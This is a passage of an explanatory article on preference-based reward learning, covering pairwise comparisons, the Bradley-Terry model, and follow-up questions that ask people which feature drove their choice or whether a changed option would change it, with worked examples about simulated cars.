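# Follow-up "why" questions after a pairwise choice: asking people which feature drove their preference

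## What a pairwise choice tells a learner, and what it leaves open

Preference-based reward learning methods work out what a person wants from a machine. The person sees examples of behaviour, usually two at a time, and picks the better one. For example, someone might watch two short clips of a simulated car changing lanes, choose one, then watch two more, until a program has enough choices to plan driving that suits them. Robotics researchers use these methods for robot arms and cars, and developers of language models use them on pairs of written answers. A choice doesn't include the person's reason for it, and since 2018 some researchers have added a short follow-up question that asks for one.

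A *comparison* is a question that shows a person two options and asks only which one they prefer. A *trajectory* is one complete stretch of behaviour, such as a car's path over several seconds. A *reward function* is a rule that scores behaviour by how much the person wants it. The program has to learn the reward function so that a planner can search for the trajectory with the highest score.

### Why ask for comparisons

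A person can teach a machine more directly by showing it what to do. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program searches for a reward function that would explain a person's demonstrations. But some behaviour is hard to demonstrate. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot arm with many joints and an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and adds that people also struggle to put a number on how good a trajectory is.

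*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) compared the workload of twelve people who answered comparisons about a robot carrying a coffee cup with that of twelve people from an earlier study who guided a robot arm by hand. On the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for those answering comparisons and 31.7 for those guiding the arm. Overall workload averaged 17.4 and 24.2, a difference that was not statistically significant in groups of this size. Without the physical item, the averages were closer, at 20.1 and 22.7, so the study could establish only a reduction in physical demand.

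Demonstrations can also be misleading, even when they are easy to give. In *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) had 15 students drive in a simulator and return later as passengers in four styles of automated car: aggressive, defensive, another participant's style, and a smoothed recording of their own driving. The students were not told that one style was their own. They tended to prefer a more defensive style than their own, with a clear gap on two of the four driving tasks, so a car that copied their driving would have driven in a way that many of them did not want. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style.

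Later research is mixed on whether people want to be driven the way they drive. In the simulator study *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), some participants preferred a style like their own, but the majority leaned towards a passive style that adapts to traffic. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) cites studies on both sides. The case for using comparisons requires only that the way people drive can differ from the way they want to be driven. Basu, Singhal and Dragan write in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) that people "might not know what they want until they see it", and a comparison shows them the options before they choose. Comparisons are also convenient for the programmer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes their continuing use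 to their simplicity and their natural fit with probabilistic models of choice.

### Features, weights and a linear reward

To learn anything general from a choice, the program needs a description of how the two options differ. A *feature* is a measurable property of an option, such as speed or distance to other cars. For driving, Basu and colleagues used seven features, among them the car's position in its lane, its alignment with the road, its distance to other cars and its speed. The program totals each feature over the trajectory and multiplies the total by a *weight*, the number saying how much that feature counts. The sum is the reward:

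R = w₁Φ₁ + w₂Φ₂ + … + wₙΦₙ

Here Φ₁ is the trajectory's total on the first feature and w₁ is that feature's weight. A reward function of this form is *linear*. The program can compute the features for any trajectory, so it only has to learn the weights.

*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) describes the linear form as a strong assumption, because a weighted sum of hand-coded features cannot express every preference. If a passenger enjoys speed on an empty motorway but dislikes it in town, the model needs a separate feature for that combination, and someone has to think of it beforehand. The linear form is still used, including in the 2026 experiments of Merker and colleagues.

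In a comparison only the differences between the options count. If both cars hold their lane equally well, lane-keeping cancels out, however much the person cares about it. A feature's *contribution* to a choice is its weight times the difference between the two options on that feature. The reward advantage of option A over option B is the sum of the contributions:

R(A) − R(B) = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ

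where d₁ is A's total on the first feature minus B's.

### From a choice to a belief about weights

People misjudge options and change their minds, so the program treats a choice as a matter of probability. The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

P(person chooses A) = exp(β·R(A)) / [exp(β·R(A)) + exp(β·R(B))]

The *rationality coefficient* β measures how reliably a person's answers follow the true reward. At β = 0, the person answers at random. If A's reward is higher by 1, the person picks A 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. In a pilot with a few drivers, Basu and colleagues estimated an average β of 1.6 for plain comparisons, at which the person would pick A 83% of the time. These figures depend on the scale of the rewards, since doubling every weight has the same effect as doubling β.

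Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, call Bradley-Terry the predominant approach to learning from pairs and explain its limits. Choices determine the scores only up to a constant, because adding ten points to every score leaves the differences between scores unchanged. The model also assumes that each option has a single score. No set of scores fits a person who tends to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the fitting procedure returns the closest approximation the model allows.

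The program's *belief* is its probability distribution over possible weights. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates it:

new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer | w)

The program raises or lowers the probability of each candidate set of weights according to how probable that set made the answer, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

There is a limit to what one such update can achieve. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) expresses the information a learner can expect from a comparison as the difference between two entropies, which measure uncertainty in bits.

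expected information = H(answer) − average of H(answer | w)

The first term is the uncertainty about which option the person will pick. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the weights were known, which is the noise in the person's choices. With two possible answers, the first term is at most one bit, and the second is never negative, so a comparison yields at most one bit on average. One bit can halve a set of equally likely candidates. With 16 equally likely sets of weights, a program would need at least four comparisons to single out the right one, and more if the answers are noisy.

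If a person makes no errors, choosing A over B establishes only that the weighted sum of the feature differences (A minus B) is positive, as Bıyık and Sadigh (2018) point out in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. The choice does not show which terms made the sum positive. It also does not fix the size of the weights, since multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves every such choice unchanged. Bıyık and Sadigh therefore cap the length of the weight vector at 1.

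### Two cars and two explanations

Suppose a person chooses car A over car B. Car A is faster and also keeps further from other cars, and both differences equal 1 on a common scale. Before the choice, the program assigns a 50% probability to each of two candidate sets of weights for speed and clearance. The weights (0.8, 0.2) describe someone who mostly wants to get there quickly, and (0.2, 0.8) describe someone who mostly wants distance from other cars.

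| Candidate weights (speed, clearance) | Contribution of speed | Contribution of clearance | Reward advantage of A | Probability of choosing A at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 73% |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 73% |

The answer is equally probable under both candidates, so the update multiplies their probabilities by the same number and the belief stays at 50/50. A different β would change the 73% equally in both rows. Showing the same pair repeatedly would not help either.

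Bıyık and colleagues give a related case, in which the two options are equally good under every candidate, so the learner learns nothing from the answer. That question is also hard for the person, who has no grounds for choosing. The question about cars A and B is easy because A is better on both counts, and a highly reliable person would choose A nearly every time. The learner still gains zero bits, since it could predict the answer equally well without knowing which candidate was right.

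Another comparison could separate the two candidates. Suppose car C is faster than car D by 1 but closer to other cars by 1. C then scores 0.6 higher than D under the first candidate and 0.6 lower under the second. At β = 1, a choice of C moves the belief from 50/50 to about 65/35 in favor of the first candidate.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons between all possible stretches of behaviour would determine the reward of every step that can occur, provided that the person's errors follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The errors help because how often someone picks A over B reveals how much better A is, whereas a person who never erred would reveal only the order. The proof depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on seeing every pair many times. Real users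 answer far fewer questions, such as 20 comparisons per method in the study by Basu, Singhal and Dragan, and ten per task in the one by Merker and colleagues.

Correlated features are also a practical problem because a pair that separates them may be hard to construct. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports this problem for a controller that adjusts to different passenger profiles. Acceleration is a feature itself but also affects motion sickness, so different weightings of the features can explain similar preferences. The paper warns against treating one profile's learned weights as estimates of the underlying coefficients.

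### When one of the features does not matter

In the car example, the person may well care about both features, and the only uncertainty is how much each one matters. The same arithmetic can do more harm when one of the features is irrelevant to the person's preference. A *spurious feature* is a property that accompanies preferred options in the data but is not the reason for the preference.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. Every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue box, and the person always prefers the large red one. Size and redness differ in the same direction in every pair, as speed and clearance do for cars A and B. A reward function that puts all its weight on redness therefore fits the answers as well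 as one that puts it all on size, and can reach zero error on the training data. A robot trained on these answers may later pick a small red box over a large blue one.

Testing the reward function on new comparisons from the same source would not expose the mistake, because those pairs share the coincidence. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022), one learned reward function ranked 96.6% of unseen pairs correctly, but a simulated arm optimising it succeeded in only 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm optimising the true reward.

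In the box example, the person could clear up the confusion with one word, and in the car example, perhaps by answering one more question. With the *feature question*, the learner asks which feature was most responsible for the preference. It interprets the answer using a separate probability formula, and "speed" would count in favour of the weights (0.8, 0.2). With the *counterfactual question*, the learner asks whether the person would still have chosen the same option if it had behaved differently in one respect, for instance if car A had kept no more distance from other cars than car B did.

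## Asking which feature mattered most

Basu and colleagues introduced the feature question to reward learning in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018). After each choice between two simulated car trajectories, they asked the person which feature was "most responsible for the difference in your preference". The person named one of the reward function's features, and the program used both the choice and the named feature to estimate the weights.

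Researchers in other fields had asked people about features before. In text classification, Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, asked people which words would help a program recognise a category of document. People judged a word in about a fifth of the time they took to label a document, and they found more than half of the most useful words. In robot teaching, Cakmak and Thomaz (2011), in *Active Learning with Mixed Query Types in Learning from Demonstration*, proposed that a robot learning to pour could ask "Does height matter at the start of pouring?" Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, then studied what people ask when learning. Twelve participants watched videos of simple tasks, such as building a "sandwich" from coloured circles, and each asked roughly 41 questions. Of these,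 82% were about features, such as whether the top circle had to be green.

These earlier questions are about whether a feature matters to a task in general, whereas Basu and colleagues ask about one pair. Dasgupta and colleagues published a more similar protocol, for classification, in 2018. When a program labels an example wrongly because it resembles an older one, a teacher supplies the right label and names a feature that distinguishes the two. *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (2025) extends the protocol to a wider range of teachers. The original version assumes that the named feature cleanly separates one group of examples from another. Preferences between car journeys seldom divide so cleanly, because a passenger can trade speed against clearance, and people make mistakes. Basu and colleagues therefore needed a formula for how likely a person with given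 weights is to name each feature.

### The probability of naming a feature

The formula has the same exponential form as the Bradley-Terry model, with features in place of trajectories:

P(person names feature k) = exp(β_f·w_k·|d_k|) / [exp(β_f·w₁·|d₁|) + … + exp(β_f·wₙ·|dₙ|)]

As before, d_k is the difference between the two options on feature k, and the bars mean that only its size counts. The program scores each feature by multiplying its weight by the size of the difference. It then turns the scores into probabilities with a *softmax*: it multiplies each score by β_f, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of the exponentials over all the features so that the probabilities add up to 1.

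The feature question has its own rationality coefficient, β_f, because people may be better at saying which option they prefer than at saying why, or the reverse. The higher β_f is, the more reliably the person names the feature with the highest score.

The formula can settle the case of cars A and B. Car A is ahead by 1 on both speed and clearance, and the candidate weights on those features are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The person chooses A, which leaves the belief at 50/50, and then says clearance mattered most.

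Under the weights (0.2, 0.8), the scores are 0.2 for speed and 0.8 for clearance. Multiplying them by β_f = 2.5, the value Basu and colleagues used to simulate imperfect users, gives 0.5 and 2.0, and the exponentials are about 1.65 and 7.39. The probability of "clearance" is therefore 7.39 / (1.65 + 7.39), or 82%. Under the weights (0.8, 0.2), the scores swap, so the probability of "clearance" is 18%. By Bayes' rule, an answer of "clearance" moves the belief from 50/50 to about 82/18 in favour of the person who mostly wants distance from other cars.

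The answer reduces the program's uncertainty about which candidate is right from one bit to about 0.69 bits, so it provides about 0.31 bits of information. The preceding comparison provided none. If people gave the same answer about three separate pairs of this kind, the belief would reach 99/1.

### How much one answer can add

A comparison yields at most one bit, but a feature question can yield more because it has as many possible answers as there are features. With n features, it yields at most log₂(n) bits on average, or about 2.8 bits for the seven driving features. A comparison and a feature question together have 14 possible combinations of answers and yield at most about 3.8 bits.

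Real answers yield much less information than this ceiling. An answer reaches it only if, before asking, the program considers every feature equally likely to be the answer, and the person makes no errors. With two features the ceiling is one bit, and the answer about cars A and B yielded less than a third of that. A more reliable person's answer would yield more information. Basu and colleagues estimated β_f at 3.8 in a pilot study with a few people. At that value, the same answer would move the belief to about 91/9 and yield 0.55 bits.

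A longer list raises the maximum information an answer can give, but it also adds more ways to answer wrongly. Suppose one feature has a score of 0.8 and the rest score zero. At β_f = 2.5, the formula gives an 88% chance that the person names the right feature from a list of two, but only a 55% chance from a list of seven. Each irrelevant feature takes a share of the probability because exp(0) is 1. People may find it easier to ignore irrelevant items than the formula implies, so a coefficient estimated with a short list may be wrong for a long one.

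### Contributions and weights

A person who names a feature is reporting how much it contributed to one choice, not how much weight they give it in general. If the options tie on an important feature, that feature contributes nothing to the choice, so a person who answers accurately will not name it.

Suppose a passenger gives clearance a weight of 0.9 and speed a weight of 0.1. Two cars keep exactly the same distance from traffic, but one is faster by 1. Clearance contributes 0 to the choice and speed contributes 0.1, so the accurate answer is "speed", even though clearance matters nine times as much to this passenger. Speed can also contribute more when the cars differ in clearance, if the difference in speed is large enough. If one car were faster by 10 and kept further from traffic by 1, speed would contribute 1.0 and clearance 0.9.

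A program that counted how often people named each feature would misjudge this passenger. The softmax formula avoids this mistake because it includes the differences. For a pair that differs by 1 in speed and ties on clearance, the probability of "speed" is 88% under the weights (0.8, 0.2) and 62% under (0.2, 0.8). The answer "speed" would then move the belief only from 50/50 to about 59/41, because that answer is likely under both sets of weights.

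What people say matters to them in general can also differ from what influences their choice between language models. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), participants first completed a survey about how much attributes such as factuality, creativity and safety mattered to them. In later conversations, they rated how well a model had performed on each attribute and how much that attribute had influenced their choice of model. The survey ratings did not correlate highly with the influence ratings. For several attributes, people who rated a model's performance highly also tended to rate the attribute's influence highly, but this link was much weaker for safety. Most of the answers may have been safe enough that safety rarely distinguished them. The correlations alone cannot show this, because people may also have misjudged what they cared about in the survey or what influenced them later.

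### When the reason repeats the choice

After a comparison and a feature question, the program has two answers to combine. Basu and colleagues multiply their probabilities:

P(choice and feature | w) = P(choice | w) × P(feature | w)

This treats the two answers as independent once the weights are known, so a mistake in choosing a car has no bearing on which feature the person names. Basu and colleagues call this a design choice, reasoning that someone can pick the wrong car and still identify the feature that mattered most.

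The assumption causes no problems for cars A and B, but it can when the features favour different cars. For example, car C is faster than car D by 1 but closer to other cars by 1. If the coefficient for the comparison is also 2.5, someone with weights (0.8, 0.2) chooses C 82% of the time, and someone with weights (0.2, 0.8) chooses it 18% of the time. The choice of C alone now moves the belief from 50/50 to 82/18 in favour of the person who wants speed.

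The person then names speed. If the program treats this as independent evidence, it multiplies by 82% and 18% again, and the belief rises to about 95/5.

Whether the program should move from 82/18 to 95/5 depends on how the person arrived at the answer. Car C's only advantage is speed, so someone who has just chosen C, even by mistake, and looks for a reason that fits the choice will say "speed" whatever their weights are. In that case the answer is certain under both candidates, and the belief should stay at 82/18. Moving to 95/5 would count the same evidence twice. The program's estimated chance of being wrong would be about one in 20, when the real chance is nearly one in five.

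Basu and colleagues mention an alternative in which the reason depends on the choice. A person could name a feature only if its contribution favoured the option they chose. The table compares the two assumptions for the same candidates, with both coefficients at 2.5.

| Pair | Person's answers | Assumption about the reason | Belief (wants speed / wants clearance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Chooses A | No reason given | 50/50 |
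| A and B | Chooses A, names clearance | Independent of the choice | 18/82 |
| A and B | Chooses A, names clearance | Must fit the choice | 18/82 |
| C and D | Chooses C | No reason given | 82/18 |
| C and D | Chooses C, names speed | Independent of the choice | 95/5 |
| C and D | Chooses C, names speed | Must fit the choice | 82/18 |
| C and D | Chooses C, names clearance | Independent of the choice | 50/50 |

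The assumptions agree for cars A and B, because both features favour A and the person could name either one as the reason. The feature question is most useful for pairs like this, where a plain comparison is least useful. For cars C and D, the value of the answer depends entirely on the assumption.

The independence assumption also predicts some explanations that few people would give. If a person with a weight of 0.5 on speed and 0.45 on clearance chooses car C, the formula gives a 47% chance that they will name clearance as most responsible, even though C's poor clearance was a reason against choosing it.

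The alternative also has trouble with mistakes. If someone who likes both speed and clearance picks car B over car A by accident, no feature favours the choice, so under the strict version of the rule they have nothing to name. In the table's last row, the strict rule would give the person's answers zero probability under both candidates, and Bayes' rule could not update the belief. A practical version would need to allow for some errors, but Basu and colleagues did not test one.

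In this example, double counting has the same effect as setting the comparison coefficient to 5 when the person's true coefficient is 2.5, which overestimates how reliably the person answers. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) found in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* that overestimating reliability harms reward learning more than underestimating it. They studied demonstrations, comparisons and commands to stop a robot, not feature questions, but the reason they give is general. A program that overestimates reliability becomes too confident and fits the person's mistakes.

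Merker and colleagues avoid the problem by naming the feature before the choice. Their robot tells the person which feature it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on it when comparing two trajectories. The formula for the choice has a separate rationality coefficient for each feature, and the program sets all the others to zero. The person gives only one answer per pair, so the program cannot count a reason twice. If the two trajectories tie on the named feature, the answer carries no information.

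For cars A and B, we would learn less from this approach than from the feature question. If the person looked only at clearance and chose A, the belief would move to about 59/41 in favour of the weights (0.2, 0.8), compared with 82/18 if they answered "clearance" to a follow-up. We would learn that the person likes clearance, but little about whether they like it more than speed.

Merker and colleagues' approach also depends on the robot identifying which feature to ask about. In their study with 12 people, drawing attention to a feature significantly improved the learned reward after ten comparisons per task, but the researchers had supplied the correct feature. In simulations where past teaching had neglected one feature, the benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. One participant in the study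 was unsure "how much to prioritize" the feature.

### Features a person dislikes

The softmax formula in Basu and colleagues' paper takes the absolute value of the difference but keeps the sign of the weight. A feature that the person strongly dislikes has a negative weight, so it gets a negative score and becomes the least likely answer.

Suppose a nervous passenger has a weight of −0.8 on speed and 0.2 on clearance. Car E is 1 unit slower than car F and keeps 1 unit more clearance from other cars. The passenger prefers E, and its lower speed contributes (−0.8) × (−1) = 0.8 to that preference, four times as much as clearance. The natural answer is therefore "speed". At β_f = 2.5, however, the formula scores speed at −0.8 and clearance at 0.2, which gives "speed" a probability of only 8%.

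A truthful answer can even lead the program to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the program initially treats this passenger and one who likes speed, with weights (0.8, 0.2), as equally likely. With a comparison coefficient of 2.5, the choice of E correctly raises the probability that the passenger dislikes speed to about 84%. The formula gives the passenger who likes speed an 82% chance of answering "speed", so when the nervous passenger truthfully gives that answer, the probability that the passenger dislikes speed falls to about 32%.

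Taking the absolute value of the whole product, weight times difference, solves the problem. Speed then scores 0.8 and the answer "speed" has a probability of 82% for both kinds of passenger. The program learns from the answer that speed matters, and from the choice whether the passenger wants more or less of it. Basu and colleagues use this version in a later equation to estimate β_f from people's answers in the pilot, but they do not explain why it differs from the earlier one.

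A designer can also avoid negative weights by defining each feature so that more of it is better. Most of the seven driving features work this way, including alignment with the road and the feature that discourages reversing. But one is highest when the car is at the edge of the road, where most people presumably do not want to drive. The weight on speed could be positive or negative, depending on the passenger.

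### Tests with simulated drivers

Basu and colleagues first tested the feature question on simulated people, whose true weights they knew. Besides the features already mentioned, the reward function included a preference for the right-hand lane. They prepared about 7,000 pairs of trajectories in 40 traffic situations. Each trajectory was optimal for some plausible reward function, so each comparison was a choice between two ways of driving. One program used only comparisons, and another added the feature question. Both selected pairs that were predicted to be informative. The researchers repeated the test with 20 different true reward functions and with different numbers of pairs, up to 40.

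They measured success by how much probability the program assigned to the true weights and all the weights close to them, and by how closely its best guess matched the true weights. They also calculated *regret*, the reward a person loses when a car drives according to the learned weights instead of the true ones.

When the simulated people made no errors, the feature question led to significantly better results on every measure, but the size of the advantage varied widely. The difference between methods accounted for about 32% of the variation that the other factors left unexplained in the probability of the true weights (F = 374), 4% in the probability of weights close to them (F = 34), 1% in regret (F = 10), and 0.6% in the match between the best guess and the truth (F = 5). The F statistic compares the difference between methods with the leftover variation in the results. The follow-up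 answers made the program much more confident in the right weights, but improved its best guess and its driving less. With perfect answers, comparisons alone can already lead to a good best guess, which leaves less room for improvement.

The next test used simulated people who made errors at rates based on the pilot. The researchers ran each condition 100 times for each of the 20 reward functions, and the feature question again did significantly better on all four measures. With so many runs, though, even a tiny difference would be statistically significant. In the pilot, people had also made more reliable choices when a feature question accompanied the comparison, so Basu and colleagues gave the two groups of simulated users different comparison coefficients. The pilot averages were 5.65 with the feature question and 1.6 without it, but a figure caption lists the opposite order, with 2 for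 the feature method and 5 for comparisons alone. If the simulations followed the pilot, some of the advantage came from more reliable choices rather than from the named features.

These simulated people also answered according to the same formulas that the program used to interpret their answers. For example, their reasons were independent of their choices, as the program assumed, so it could not count evidence twice. The tests show that the method works if people answer as the formulas describe, but not whether they do.

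Basu and colleagues relaxed one part of this match by fixing the program's β_f at 2.5 while varying the simulated people's true coefficient from zero (random answers) to infinity (perfect answers). Performance ranged from about the level of comparisons alone to the level that perfect answers allow, so even random answers did little harm in this test.

The test was lenient in two ways. The simulated people never made a mistake in the comparisons, so their choices kept moving the belief back towards the truth. Their errors in naming features were also random, so they tended to cancel out over many questions. A person who always gave the same plausible but wrong reason would move the belief in the same direction every time.

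The researchers deliberately chose a cautious coefficient of 2.5, below their pilot estimate of 3.8. Ghosal and colleagues' findings support that caution. Ghosal and colleagues prove that the probability of a wrong answer under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. In the example of cars A and B, if a person who mostly wants clearance says "speed" by mistake, the probability the program assigns to the correct weights falls from 50% to 18% at an assumed coefficient of 2.5 and to 9% at 3.8. At an infinite coefficient it falls to zero, and no later answer can raise it. Ghosal and colleagues recommend erring on the low side and estimating a separate coefficient for each kind of question. To estimate it, they ask people to answer according to a known reward function and measure how often they follow it. A designer could do the same for feature questions.

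### The study with ten people

Basu and colleagues then tried the method on ten undergraduate and graduate students, all with at least a year of driving experience. Each student answered 20 comparisons without a follow-up and 20 with one, and could skip a feature question when unsure. The program learned a separate reward function from each set of answers, so there were two cars for each student, one for each method.

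Since nobody knew the students' true weights, the researchers asked the students to judge the results. In each of ten new traffic situations, a student saw how both of their cars would drive and chose between them. In 74% of these choices, students picked the car that had learned from feature questions. They also rated it significantly higher on whether it did what they wanted and what they expected, whether they would like to ride in it, and whether it balanced safety and efficiency correctly.

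This evidence is more persuasive than the simulations in one respect, because the answers came from real people who explained their choices in their usual ways. If the students' reasons had been mostly noise or badly misleading, the cars that learned from them would probably not have won so often. The judgements were also about the driving, which is what matters to a passenger, rather than the accuracy of a set of weights.

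The sample is small. Ten students made ten choices each, or about 100 in total. If these choices were independent, the margin of error around 74% would be about nine percentage points. But a student whose first car drove badly would probably reject it in scene after scene, so the real margin is probably wider. Basu and colleagues report statistical tests for the ratings but not for the 74%.

The study also compared the methods after the same number of pairs, not the same number of answers. Students who answered every feature question gave 40 answers with the feature method and 20 with the other. Each method also selected its own pairs, so the result could reflect the named features, the choice of pairs, or both. A third group that saw the feature method's pairs without answering the follow-up would have helped to separate these effects.

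### Features that people can recognise

People have to understand the listed features to answer a feature question. Basu and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method. The method worked for driving because people already think about speed and distance, but a neural network may base its reward on features that have no everyday name.

Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz studied how far this limits people in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (2018). They asked students to help a robot sort groceries by choosing useful features from a list of 84, such as an object's colour, its weight and the position of the robot's joints. When the robot had only 12 training examples, it sorted more accurately with features people picked than with features an automatic method picked. With 100 examples, accuracy was about equal.

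In a follow-up survey, 48 people chose features for three other tasks. Their choices largely matched feature lists from earlier research for the game Pac-Man and for a robot moving through a crowd. They did not match for a firefighting robot that had to tell fire from smoke in thermal images, where the useful features included the skewness of the pixel intensities. Bullard and colleagues conclude that people can select useful features only when they understand what the features mean. The researchers asked about tasks in general rather than single choices, but someone who doesn't understand a feature is unlikely to know whether it influenced a choice.

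Unfamiliar terms can confuse people even when the idea is simple. In the study by Raghavan and colleagues, the abbreviation "ct" was a strong sign that a news article was about company earnings, but someone who didn't know it stood for cents might have dismissed it. Cakmak and Thomaz give the example of an arm's "orientation around the y-axis", which a robot can measure exactly but an inexperienced teacher may not understand. They suggest the robot could demonstrate the feature by moving back and forth along it while keeping everything else still. A driving program could similarly show the same journey at two speeds before using the word "speed".

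It is harder to say which feature mattered most when features overlap. Three of the seven driving features describe where the car is on the road: its distance from the centre of the lane, its distance from the road's edge and whether it is in the right-hand lane. Drifting sideways may change all three at once. A passenger who dislikes the drifting may not know which to name, and each answer would raise a different weight.

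The list may also leave out the real reason. None of the seven features measures how sharply the car brakes or accelerates. A passenger who chose a car because it braked gently could skip the question or pick the closest item. If they picked distance to other cars, for example, the program would increase its belief that they want more distance.

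## Asking whether the choice would change

People who name the feature that drove their choice don't say how much they would give up for it. A passenger who says "clearance" might accept a car that is 15 km/h slower, or 50 km/h slower, in return for an extra metre of clearance. Researchers can narrow that range with the counterfactual question: would the person still choose the same option if one feature changed and everything else stayed the same? If the choice changes, that feature must be responsible, as in a controlled experiment.

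### From answers to an exchange rate

Suppose car G is 10 km/h faster than car H, H keeps 1 m more clearance from other cars, and the two tie on every other feature. The passenger chooses H. Let w_c be the weight on one metre of clearance and w_s the weight on one km/h of speed, and assume for now that the passenger likes speed, so that w_s is positive. If the passenger makes no errors, H must have the higher reward:

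1 × w_c − 10 × w_s > 0, so w_c / w_s > 10

One metre is therefore worth more than 10 km/h to this passenger. The ratio w_c / w_s is the *exchange rate* between the two features, in km/h per metre. The choice sets a lower limit of 10 on this rate but no upper limit.

The learner then asks whether the passenger would still choose H if it had only 0.5 m more clearance than G. The passenger says yes, so half a metre is worth more than 10 km/h. The passenger says no at 0.25 m, so a quarter of a metre is worth less than 10 km/h. A whole metre is therefore worth between 20 and 40 km/h.

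| H's extra clearance | Passenger's answer | Inequality | What the learner knows about the exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m (the original choice) | H | w_c > 10 w_s | Above 10 |
| 0.5 m | Still H | 0.5 w_c > 10 w_s | Above 20 |
| 0.25 m | No longer H | 0.25 w_c < 10 w_s | Between 20 and 40 |

The choice flips somewhere between 0.25 m and 0.5 m. At the flip point, the two cars are equally good, so the inequality becomes an equation. If the flip point is 0.4 m, then 0.4 w_c = 10 w_s, and the exchange rate is 25.

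The same reasoning works when the options differ on many features. If the learner proposes to worsen feature k of the chosen option by an amount δ, the answer "still the same" means that:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ > w_k·δ

The left side is the chosen option's original reward advantage, with each difference d taken as the chosen option minus the other. The flip point is the δ at which the two sides are equal. It expresses the whole advantage in units of one feature, so when several features differ, a single flip point doesn't isolate the exchange rate between any two of them. Flip points on two features for the same pair of options give the exchange rate between those features. With an exchange rate of 25, the passenger would stop choosing H if it lost 0.6 m of clearance, or if it became another 15 km/h slower. Both losses cancel the same advantage, so 0.6 m is worth 15 km/h, and dividing 15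 by 0.6 recovers the exchange rate of 25.

Asking whether the passenger would still choose H if it kept the same clearance as G can also test the assumption that the passenger likes speed. The only remaining difference would be that H is 10 km/h slower, so a passenger who would still choose H must prefer the slower car. An answer of "speed" to the feature question could not show this.

### When the feature question adds nothing

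Like car C in the earlier example, H has only one advantage, and a passenger would choose it only if that advantage outweighs its lower speed. If passengers made no errors, everyone who chose H would answer the feature question with "clearance", whether their exchange rate was 11 or 100, so the answer would add no information beyond the choice.

For cars A and B, where A was ahead by 1 on both speed and clearance, asking which feature mattered is more useful than asking about a small alteration. If A had only matched B's clearance, it would still have been faster, and both kinds of passenger would still have chosen it. To tell them apart, the alteration has to leave A with 1 less clearance than B. The altered pair then has the same feature differences as cars C and D, and asking which of those two cars a passenger prefers would already distinguish the two kinds.

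### Allowing for errors

Real answers are less reliable than these inequalities require. A program can allow for mistakes by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the altered pair:

P(still chooses the same option | w) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β_c·(reward advantage − w_k·δ))]

Here β_c is the rationality coefficient for counterfactual answers.

For example, suppose the program initially gives equal probability to exchange rates of 15 and 30, the weights are scaled so that 10 km/h of speed is worth 1, and both coefficients are 2.5. The choice of H raises the probability of the higher rate to about 56%, and the answer "still H at 0.5 m" raises it to about 74%. If the program treated answers as error-free, it would rule out the lower rate, because a passenger with a rate of 15 should have switched to G.

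Errors also limit how precisely a series of questions can locate a flip point. As the alteration approaches that point, the two cars become more equally appealing to the passenger, and the answers become closer to random. Without errors, five more questions, each at the midpoint of the remaining range, would narrow the 25 cm between 0.25 m and 0.5 m to less than 1 cm.

As with the feature question, the program treats errors in the follow-up as independent of errors in the original choice. A passenger who wants to seem consistent might say "still H" too readily, and the program would then overestimate the value of clearance.

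### Describing the change or showing it

No study appears to have directly tested the verbal counterfactual question in reward learning. The inequalities follow from the linear reward model, but they don't show how reliably people can answer the question. Research on related questions gives some guidance.

The questions most similar to counterfactual ones come from preference elicitation, the field that designs questions to find out what people value. *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) uses yes/no questions that ask people to bound the point at which they would be indifferent rather than state it. It also uses "local" comparisons, which ask about a few attributes and tell the person to treat the others as fixed at reference levels. The paper describes local comparisons as natural and easy to answer. A counterfactual question about a car combines a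 yes/no bound with a local comparison.

A learner can ask the question in words or show the altered behaviour. Asking in words is easier because it doesn't require planning and rendering a new trajectory. But the passenger then has to imagine how half a metre less clearance would feel at speed, and one argument for comparisons was that people may not know what they want until they see it. They may also be wrong about what drove their choice.

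If the learner shows the altered car H next to car G, the follow-up is a new comparison, so the program can use the ordinary formula without a separate coefficient. The altered car has to be compared with G, not with the original H, because a passenger who prefers the original H to a version with less clearance reveals only that they like clearance, not how much speed they would give up for it. Some methods make altered pairs without asking a person, by swapping features between examples.

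### When one feature cannot change alone

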